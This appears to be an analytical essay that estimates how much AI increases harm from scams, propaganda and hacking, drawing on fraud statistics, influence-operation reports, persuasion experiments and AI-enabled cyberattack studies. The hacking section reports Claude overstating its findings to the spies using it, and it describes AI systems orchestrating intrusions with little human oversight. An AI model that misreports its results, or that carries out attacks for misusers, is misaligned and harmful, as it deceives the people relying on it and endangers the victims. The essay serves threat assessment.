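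A difference of six people is a small basis for predicting what a criminal gang would gain. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Volunteers were asked to install a free app, which is much easier than sending someone their savings. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's suggestion. The study also required volunteers to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time.

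### Why a bad story can be good business

Even if AI gets more people to respond, the scammer may not make more money. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that email scammers use the notorious Nigerian story because they don't want the extra replies a less familiar one would bring. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that may take hours, and most sceptical people who reply will drop out before they pay. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

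In Herley's model, the expected profit from writing to *N* people is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

Here *d* is the share of people who would pay if the scammer worked on them, *t* is the share of those people who reply, and *G* is what each of those who reply brings in after costs. A share *f* of everyone else also replies, and each of those conversations costs the scammer *C*. A more believable story increases both *t* and *f*. Since potential victims are rare, a small increase in *f* can cancel the gain from a large increase in *t*.

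Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom could eventually be talked into paying $2,000. The numbers are invented.

| | Absurd story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 500 | 10,000 |
| Victims who pay | 50 | 80 |
| Taken from victims | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | $90,000 | −$40,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 50 cents | $99,750 | $155,000 |

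The believable story gets 20 times as many replies, but it loses money when human labour costs $20 a conversation. A scammer who used AI only to write a better opening email would therefore be worse off. If AI also conducts the conversations for 50 cents each, the believable story becomes the more profitable choice, and victims lose 60% more. Switching to it is worthwhile once a conversation costs less than about $6.30.

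AI may already have removed this constraint for some scams. The dating-app studio had little reason to screen anyone, because its characters could talk to thousands of people at once and users paid in small amounts as they went. Labour still limited the romance-baiting gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied up to 2025. Workers had to learn a person's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and managers then decided whether to continue. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI billed by the message.

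Lower AI prices could change that, but the gangs would then face another limit. In all 145 interviews, insiders described handing victims over to senior staff for the final stage, when victims pay the largest sums. One Myanmar operation had about 300 people, 87% of whom found victims and built trust. If AI tripled the number of victims these workers could prepare, the remaining 40 or so people, who also handled management, money laundering and technology, would have three times as many to deal with. Losses would triple only if the gang trained more people for the final stage or let AI do part of that work, which insiders considered too risky. Otherwise it would have to keep turning victims away, though it could choose the richest.

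### AI on the victims' side

People also use AI to avoid scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. It also found that ChatGPT had helped someone recognise the scam in each scam operation covered by its October 2025 report.

Even if people use ChatGPT to check for scams three times as often as scammers use it, it doesn't necessarily prevent three times as much harm as it causes. A scammer can write one text message with ChatGPT and send it to 10,000 phones, while a person who pastes that message into ChatGPT protects only themselves. Many people who ask are already suspicious and might not have paid anyway. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises. An estimate of AI's overall effect on fraud losses should still subtract the losses that ChatGPT's advice prevents, but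 nobody has measured them.

AI can help a potential victim more when something in the messages looks wrong. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge emails, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms, because a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on AI-written scam dialogues. Meta's filter flagged 98% of the tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any romance-baiting conversation, because a friendly chat about someone's day contains nothing for such a filter to catch.

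### What total losses can tell us

A large increase in what scammers take because of AI might show up in national statistics, but total losses can't show how much they would have risen without AI. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that Americans made 181,565 complaints about cryptocurrency fraud to the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of more than $11 billion, up 22% in a year. Losses were already rising before scammers had chatbots.

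Complaints also give a distorted picture of the typical scam. The FBI's figures imply an average loss of more than $60,000 per cryptocurrency complaint. Chainalysis estimated the average cryptocurrency scam loss in 2025 at $2,764, according to the financial newspaper Investment Executive. People who lose a few hundred dollars probably seldom write to the FBI, so if AI led to a wave of small thefts, they might barely show up in the FBI's complaint figures.

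*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America study that tried to correct for unreported fraud. The study estimated total losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI figure is also about seven times the $893 million reported in complaints that the FBI tagged as AI-related, so it seems to be the FBI's number scaled up, with the same weaknesses as a measure of uplift.

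Chainalysis's totals don't depend on complaints, and they are harder to reconcile with a huge effect from AI. Burns Koven reported that scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, a period that began before ChatGPT. The firm expects its estimate for 2025 to exceed $17 billion once it has identified more scams. If the final figure is close to that, scammers' takings have grown by 42% at most. If AI had multiplied takings by 4.5 for gangs that used to collect only a quarter of the money, the total would have grown by almost 90%, other things being equal.

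Investment Executive reported that the average loss rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, and that Chainalysis attributed the increase partly to AI. Dividing each year's total by its average loss implies at least 15 million losses in 2024 but only about 6 million in 2025. If so, scammers took larger sums less often, whereas the gangs with links to AI vendors stood out for making more transfers of about the same size. Either something other than AI tools caused most of the change between the two years, or at least one of these averages is misleading.

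All of these totals may still change a lot. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, a year after the estimate was first published. Police action and better warnings may also have reduced losses while AI increased them. The modest growth in cryptocurrency scams is therefore compatible with AI helping scammers take more money, but it suggests AI is unlikely to have multiplied most scammers' takings several times.

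## Do propagandists who use AI reach or persuade more people?

Scammers can measure their success by the money they take, but propagandists who want people to distrust a government or vote for a party have no comparable measure. Nobody can see an opinion change, and people who change their minds rarely know exactly why. Someone else also usually pays for the campaign. For these reasons, propaganda resembles advertising more than any other kind of misuse does, and sometimes the same people do both. One Kenyan marketer had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous praise for a minister who had stopped a rise in electricity prices. According to Anthropic, the marketer used the same template to promote retail brands.

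### What the sponsor sees

A sponsor who relies on a propaganda contractor's reports has the same principal-agent problem as a manager who relies on an ad buyer's. AI can make this worse by making it easier to produce impressive numbers and write reports.

An Istanbul technology company sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and marketed the platform as "military-grade". The platform controlled more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, and its dashboards counted the likes and views those accounts generated. Suppose a client pays $10,000 for a month in which a politician's posts get a million views, 990,000 from the platform's own accounts and 10,000 from real people. The client appears to pay one cent per view but actually pays $1 per view by a real person. If AI then doubles the number of fake views, the apparent price per view falls by almost half, although no more people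 have seen the posts.

Clients may know that the engagement they request is fake. Whoever requested a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account knew they were artificial, and may have hoped that looking popular would win him real supporters. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

Contractors also use AI to write up their work. A social media team at a private technology company, working for provincial governments in China, probably ran one of the two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. The team had ChatGPT draft and polish its work reports. The goals in those reports included keeping accounts open long-term, giving them believable everyday lives, and preparing backups in case a platform closed them. A contractor can meet these goals without changing anyone's mind.

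OpenAI didn't publish any results that the Chinese team claimed, so we can't tell whether the team misled its clients. There is less doubt that the Russian operators misled a superior, because they took credit for unrelated events in a message they wrote with ChatGPT's help.

AI could still increase the total amount of propaganda by bringing in new contractors. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. If those firms find clients who couldn't afford a campaign before, they will produce propaganda that wouldn't otherwise exist, even if each campaign is as weak as the old ones.

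### How far campaigns spread

Investigators can't see opinions change, so they usually measure how far a campaign's content spreads. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed six categories for this, which researchers can assign from public evidence while an operation is still running.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
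| Two | It spreads to several platforms or several communities, but not both | The French agency's fake news sites |
| Three | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank run from Russia |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | The Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it | The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 |
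| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases discussed here |

The French agency's network shows that publishing in high volume can achieve little. Its roughly 70 sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people, and the operation stayed in Category Two. By contrast, the Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four largely through a single radio station.

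The Wagner Group created and funded that station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017, years before Claude was available. The Russian operator would still have had a transmitter and an audience without Claude, so the Category Four rating can't simply be credited to AI.

Anthropic found the same pattern among people who used Claude to write for Russian state media. The published items that investigators could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. Across all of Anthropic's cases, the widest real reach came through state-run radio and television, which already had audiences. AI makes text easier to produce, but the fake news sites had plenty of text and lacked readers.

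OpenAI's cases also suggest that how propagandists distribute content matters more than how much they produce. In August 2026, OpenAI put the International Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts promoting the institute got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's October report found that, across its cases, stories tended to spread further through real news outlets than through fake accounts.

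A higher category on the scale doesn't always mean a bigger audience. A story that appears in a newspaper with 5,000 readers can reach Category Four, while a video that a million people watch in one community on one platform stays in Category One. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the content.

Researchers outside the AI companies have come to similar conclusions about reach. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations that used AI. They found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale but, contrary to many experts' expectations, had not made the propaganda more sophisticated. The content remained poor, with broken grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and instructions to the AI left in the text by mistake. Judging by likes, comments and shares, few real people responded.

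However, in two of their cases, how successful the operation looks depends on the measure. The YouTube channels of Shadow Play, a pro-China network, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubted that this reflected real interest, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But plenty of people watch videos without commenting. Posts by the Russian operation CopyCop got minimal engagement, yet the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference judged that it had achieved very high visibility. Crude mistakes also make an operation easier to catch, so the documented cases may make AI propaganda look less effective than it is.

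### One propaganda site before and after AI

The clearest evidence of a gain comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from sites such as the Russian state broadcaster RT and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some of the rewritten articles contained notes from the model, such as a reminder that the tone should be cynical about NATO and the US government.

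Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after it adopted AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, so they measured the increase against the busier period before that. Using the slower months would have shown a larger increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics, since the operators could now give articles from mainstream sources the slant they wanted.

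Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This is quite a strong result for the AI, because writers at other outlets wrote most of the older articles.

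But AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. Copying and pasting is quick, so the operators could probably have published more without AI. They may have decided to expand the site and adopted AI as part of that plan. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other changes inside the operation.

They also didn't compare the site's audience before and after. Publishing more articles spreads more propaganda only if people read more overall. Suppose 1,000 people visit a site every day and read two articles each. If the site goes from 50 new articles a day to 120, 2.4 times as many, people still read 2,000 articles a day, and the average article's readership falls from 40 to about 17. Total reading rises only if the extra articles attract new visitors or lead existing visitors to read more.

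DC Weekly helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the yacht story, and so did members of Congress, which would be enough for Category Five. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper, so AI could have helped the yacht story spread by producing them, even if hardly anyone read them. Testing this would require showing people the same false story on a site full of other articles and on a nearly empty one.

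A false story that many people see may still not affect how they vote. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied a campaign that predated current AI tools. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential election and recorded the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. They estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts.

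Most of those people would have seen very few. One percent of the users in the study accounted for 70% of exposures, and strong Republicans, who already tended to favour Donald Trump, were the most heavily exposed. In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If AI had doubled the number of Russian posts, they would have made up about 5% of the posts from these three sources instead of 3%.

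More accounts might not have helped much either, because 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts that appeared in people's feeds. AI makes it cheap to run another thousand accounts, but most of them would probably have been among the 99% that hardly anyone saw.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their main estimate was that exposure had lowered the Trump vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, a rise of 0.78 points among Twitter users would be about 0.16 points among all adults, which is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin.

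The study was observational and covered only text posts on one platform, not the Russian operation's other activities, such as hacking. It is also weak evidence about AI that can hold a conversation, which the Russian operators didn't have in 2016.

### Changing minds in conversation

Unlike a tweet, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Two large studies from 2025 tested how well this works in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, had people talk to one of 19 language models, and Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, tested 12 models across three elections. Both found that conversations with AI could shift people's political views. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight ways of instructing the models. Telling them to rely on information worked best, adding 2.26 percentage points to the effect of a plain request to persuade.

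To estimate uplift, we also need to know how well propagandists could persuade people without AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that neither study tested the models against political ads under the same conditions. They ran that test in August 2025 with 12,988 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The table shows how many more people took the promoted position than in a control group that saw no political message.

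| Position promoted | Chatbots, on average | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
| The federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |

The second ad figure comes from an earlier experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), and the researchers adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. That paper found that chatbots were only about as persuasive as ads, so the newer models seem to have become more persuasive than ads within a year. None of them refused to argue for the assigned position in any conversation.

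The comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because they wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times as many as a speaker can fit into a 30- to 60-second ad. But holding someone's attention for longer may be a real advantage of conversation, so it would be wrong to correct for it completely.

These effects also fade. In a 2025 experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for the lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, but only about five points remained five weeks later. The 2026 figures come from questions answered immediately after the conversation, so the lasting effects are probably smaller than those in the table.

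### From a paid participant to a passing stranger

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them for their attention. Someone scrolling past a propagandist's post hasn't agreed to read it or been paid to, and may look at it for only a second. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to measure this gap by running ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. One ad offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

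At that rate, showing the ad to 10,000 people would lead to about 88 conversations. If each conversation had the five-point effect that remained after five weeks in the experiment, about four people would end up with a different opinion. If all 10,000 had talked to the chatbot as paid participants, the number would have been 500.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it costs to persuade one voter. A chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, including the cost of finding someone to talk to. Dividing by the five-point effect gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for YouTube video ads, assuming a price of five cents per viewer, so chatbots looked cheaper.

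That conclusion depends almost entirely on how much of each effect remains outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbots would keep all of their effect and the ads only 1%. The 1% was the lowest of 12 estimates they had collected from experts, and the median was 14%. The table shows the costs under other assumptions.

| Share of the effect that survives | Cost per voter, video ads | Cost per voter, chatbots |
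|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbots 100% (the published estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341–526 |

If ads keep more than about 2% of their effect, they cost less than even the cheapest chatbot. The more persuasive models of late 2025 don't change this much. If they doubled the effect of a conversation, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $24 and $37 at best, still several times the $7 for ads. But people who choose to talk to a chatbot may be more attentive than people waiting for an ad to finish, so there is no reason to discount both effects by the same amount. Chen and colleagues present their calculation as a rough exercise and point out both assumptions.

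Recruitment is also hard to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A covert operation could avoid recruiting people by having its chatbots reply to strangers' posts. The chatbots might not need to disclose that they were AI, since the chatbot in the experiment was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Nobody has measured how many strangers would keep answering.

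The platform's algorithm also affects who sees a propagandist's ads and posts. In 2026, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written ads for a travel article on Meta in Britain (*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*). They tailored some versions to women, men, young adults or people over 55 by adapting the tone or choosing themes that might appeal to them. None of the three tailoring methods reliably increased the share of people who reacted to the ad. Among women, 27% reacted to the version with an adapted tone, 21% to the version for a general audience, and 26% to a picture with no text.

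Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so a difference of less than about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The text had a clearer effect on who saw the ad. When the researchers let Meta choose the audience, about 14% of the people who saw the picture without text were over 55. Adding text in a tone meant for older people cut that to 8%, evidently because Meta's algorithm rated the ad a better match for other people.

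El Fraihi and colleagues didn't include ads written by humans, and liking a travel ad is very different from changing a political opinion, so their experiment can't show whether AI writes better propaganda than people do. It does show that text designed for an audience may never reach that audience. A survey experiment can't detect this because the researchers deliver the message themselves.

### What sceptics and their critics disagree about

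Communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the philosopher Dan Williams have argued that fears about AI propaganda are exaggerated. They argue mainly that people could already find far more false stories than they had time to read, and that those who read them mostly looked for stories that fitted their existing beliefs. Producing more stories, or slightly better ones, therefore does little to increase demand. Williams also stresses how hard it is to change anyone's political views. The findings on Russian accounts in 2016 fit this argument well, and so does the lack of readers for 8,913 articles.

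Critics can reply that this evidence is mostly about posts and articles, while the strongest experimental results are about conversations. An effect that is tiny on average could still matter in a close election or in a country with few independent media. Listeners in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, may have fewer ways to check a story than Twitter users in Wisconsin. These are reasons to keep looking for effects, but none shows that AI has already changed many minds.

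Another reply is that many operations don't try to persuade the public at all. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral and underrates those that don't need a wide audience. Daepp and eight co-authors (2025) interviewed people who make or fight AI propaganda in Taiwan and India, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. Some of the uses they studied were open, so they don't count as covert misuse.

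Harassment is perhaps the best example. One of the Chinese campaigns from June 2026 tried to insult the dissident Li Ying and other critics of the government. A thousand abusive messages can frighten or exhaust the recipient even if nobody else sees them, so volume matters for harassment in a way it doesn't for persuasion. An operation can therefore stay in Category One and still do serious harm. But ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li, and OpenAI didn't report how the campaign's messages affected the targets.

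Other operations write for search engines. The French agency's articles contained three or four links to other pages on the same site, and Anthropic concluded that they were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Low engagement soon after publication doesn't prove such a plan has failed, because readers might arrive months later through a search. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also suggest that mass-produced propaganda could contaminate AI training data. Researchers could test both ideas by checking search results and chatbot answers over time, but Anthropic published no search rankings for the sites.

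Some operations target only a few powerful people. An actor whom Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under the borrowed name of a real Sudanese human rights group. Changing one diplomat's position might have mattered more than a million views. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony had reached its intended audience, and rated the operation Category Three because of its social media activity.

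Propagandists may also aim to please a sponsor, but this supports the sceptics, because it would explain heavy AI use even if the propaganda doesn't work. If a contractor is really paid to produce a monthly report, AI may be extremely useful to the contractor and still waste the sponsor's money. The public might even be better off if the sponsor would otherwise have spent that money on something more effective.

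The sceptics' argument is weakest when an operation impersonates someone its targets already trust. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate the activist's style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The operators didn't have to recruit strangers or get past an algorithm, because the contacts already trusted the person they thought was writing. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two and did not report whether the contacts changed their views.

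## Do hackers who use AI do more damage?

Hackers get quicker and clearer feedback than propagandists. They can see right away whether a stolen password opens an account, or whether they can read the names in a company's customer database. So if a hacker keeps using AI for months, we can reasonably infer that it helps them break into computer systems, or at least saves them work.

AI can make this feedback less reliable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies whose AI, Claude, often overstated its findings and sometimes supplied passwords that didn't work. The spies had to check its results, which they were able to do. Other people carry on despite the feedback. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published a study of AI conversation logs that hackers had left on computers. In one log, an AI tried about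 1.9 million passwords without success, and the user asked for bigger batches along the way. The user had little reason to stop, because a wrong guess takes almost no effort.

Even with perfect feedback, hackers wouldn't know what they would have achieved without AI. Suppose a hacker used to break into ten companies a month, working full time. With AI, the hacker breaks into eight a month while working only one week in four. Almost anyone would keep using AI, even though there are two fewer victims a month. If the hacker worked full time at the new pace, there would be 32. Steady use of AI therefore doesn't show whether the number of victims has risen or fallen.

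### What the most successful hackers stole

Some hackers who relied heavily on AI have done serious damage. The French-speaking activist who worked entirely on stolen AI keys broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. They took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

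Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates worked fast. One went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. In another case, hackers used a single stolen login token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In one of the more serious cases, the hackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

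Claude clearly did much of the work in these cases. But Anthropic doesn't report what the activist or the affiliates could do before they had Claude, and ShinyHunters was already known for several large thefts. The activist got into a third of their targets, but to estimate the uplift from AI, we would need the success rate of similar activists without it.

Speed is also hard to interpret, because its effect on damage depends on how likely the victim is to notice the hacker. If a company has a 2% chance each hour of noticing an intruder, a three-hour theft has a 94% chance of finishing unnoticed, while a three-day theft has only a 23% chance. Working faster therefore makes the hacker four times as likely to succeed. If the chance of noticing is only 0.02% an hour, those figures become 99.9% and 98.6%. Speed then makes almost no difference to that victim, although the hacker can use the time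 saved to rob someone else.

### A campaign that mostly failed

The November 2025 spying campaign had much less success. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Yet investigators confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions".

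Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked what good the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether the hackers would have broken into more targets by doing more of the work themselves. The answer depends on how many targets they could have attacked by hand. Suppose that four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and that skilled people working by hand succeed 40% of the time. If the group had only enough staff to attack five targets by hand, it would have broken into two, so AI doubled the number of break-ins despite a much lower success rate. If it had enough staff to attack all 30, it would have broken into 12, eight more than with AI. Anthropic described the group as well resourced, so the second possibility is plausible.

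The low number of successes may also have other causes. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over ten days, which may have cut some attacks short. Big technology companies and governments are presumably harder to break into than the think tanks and small media outlets that an activist might attack. So we can't conclude from the activist's higher success rate that AI became better at hacking between the two campaigns.

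Some critics doubted that AI had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted one security researcher who called the affair a marketing stunt, and reported another's complaint that Anthropic had published no technical traces for outsiders to check.

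Later evidence has resolved most of these doubts. Anthropic's September 2026 report included technical traces from many of its hacking cases. Talos, which works from hackers' own files rather than an AI company's records, analysed a toolkit called Hephaestus that could carry out an attack without human action, from initial research to lasting access. Its operators used it in several campaigns over a few months and broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

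The doubts about damage are harder to dismiss. According to Ars Technica, many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old package of hacking tools. They agreed that such packages are useful but thought the tools had not meaningfully increased hackers' capabilities or the severity of attacks. If they are right, hackers have already used one kind of tool heavily without becoming much more dangerous. But the researchers were giving their judgement, not reporting a measurement, and AI, unlike Metasploit, can read a stranger's network and decide what to try next.

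### Cheaper labour and familiar methods

Anthropic argues that AI makes hacking more harmful because familiar methods now take less labour while payoffs stay much the same, so more victims become worth attacking. The argument is plausible, but it may be too cautious in one respect, because AI may also be raising hackers' success rate. A familiar method can still exploit a flaw that nobody knew about, and defenders can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of. The activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, with an attack program that Claude helped to develop. A Chinese-speaking group had AI search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

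The assumption about payoffs is weaker. If AI doubles the supply of stolen records, buyers may pay less for each. If the price halves, hackers earn the same total as before, but twice as many people have had their data stolen. Even if we could measure hackers' income, it would then be a poor guide to harm.

The effect also depends on whether AI saves labour on building a tool, which a hacker does only once, or on carrying out each attack. If AI reduces the labour per attack, existing hackers have a reason to go after more victims. If it only reduces the labour of building the tool, hackers who already have one gain little, but starting becomes worthwhile for new people. For example, someone who expects to make $5,000 from a tool won't pay a programmer $10,000 to write it, but will pay $500 to have AI write it.

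In Anthropic's data, hackers appear to use AI mostly to build tools. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to develop malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Between the first and second halves of that year, use shifted somewhat from building tools to working inside networks, which is what we would expect if AI were starting to reduce the cost of each attack.

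One of Talos's cases shows how the effort of setting up an attack can be confused with the effort spent on each target. A hacker used AI to write software that collects passwords and keys from badly protected websites. The target list had 9,180 entries, and the files that Talos recovered held data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. A person who spent half an hour on each entry would have worked 85 hours for each victim. But once AI had written the software, it could scan the list as an ordinary program, as others did long before AI. So AI may have mainly made it easier to get started, rather than making poor targets worth attacking.

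None of this measures what the hackers would have done without AI. Anthropic still has only its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would once have needed teams. Even if that judgement is correct, the amount of uplift could differ greatly between hackers. A lone activist who was stealing access to AI probably couldn't have hired a team, so AI may well have made most of that campaign possible. The Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, apparently worked for a state that could have assigned more people to the job, so AI may have saved salaries or freed staff for other spying.

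### Does AI help beginners or experts?

Anthropic titled one part of its September report "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The study of banned accounts seems to support this. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and found that it was only weakly related to the hacker's technical skill. After they removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining parts was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of their variation.

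The number of different hacking techniques for which an account used AI was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. This matters for any argument that infers harm from adoption, because using AI for many different tasks is one kind of heavy use. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands itself, but accounts that used only the ordinary chat interface had similar scores.

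Guru and colleagues concluded that the most dangerous hackers stand out by orchestration, which means setting AI up to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Their main example is the Chinese campaign of November 2025, which scored the full 100 points. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as the campaign's 30, but in the campaign AI linked the techniques together and decided what to do next.

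This was also the campaign with only a handful of successes, so a high score doesn't mean a lot of damage. The score adds up the threat the hacker poses, how much AI contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware can score highly even if nobody has fallen victim to it. Guru and colleagues chose this method to show defenders which cases deserve attention, and they note that the scores don't predict whether attacks succeed. Because AI's contribution is part of the score, people who delegate more to AI tend to score higher whatever happens to their victims.

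The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures don't cover everyone Anthropic banned, let alone all hackers.

Talos seems to have reached the opposite conclusion, that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. It found that beginners could use AI to build malicious tools, but the tools barely worked and the beginners struggled to improve them. One person with little understanding of programming got AI to write software for flooding websites with traffic, then constantly needed its help to keep the software running. Skilled hackers, by contrast, built elaborate systems for breaking into networks or finding new flaws.

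Talos's evidence has its own weaknesses. Talos could study only hackers who carelessly left their logs where researchers could find them. It also judged hackers' skill largely from the same files that showed their results, so a hacker may have looked less skilled because the project went badly. And it described a series of cases without reporting how often skilled and unskilled hackers succeeded.

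The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Guru and colleagues measured how worrying an account's use of AI was, while Talos looked at how well people's projects worked. In a hypothetical case, AI could make beginners dangerous for the first time and still help experts more, even though the experts' work is equally damaging with or without it.

| | Number of people | Break-ins each without AI | Break-ins each with AI | Extra break-ins in total |
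|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Experts | 50 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

Skill matters more here than before, since the gap between an expert and a beginner has grown from ten break-ins to 28. Beginners still cause two thirds of the extra break-ins because there are so many of them. But if an expert's break-in does ten times as much damage as a beginner's, experts cause most of the extra harm. Neither study shows how many hackers of each kind there are or how much damage they do.

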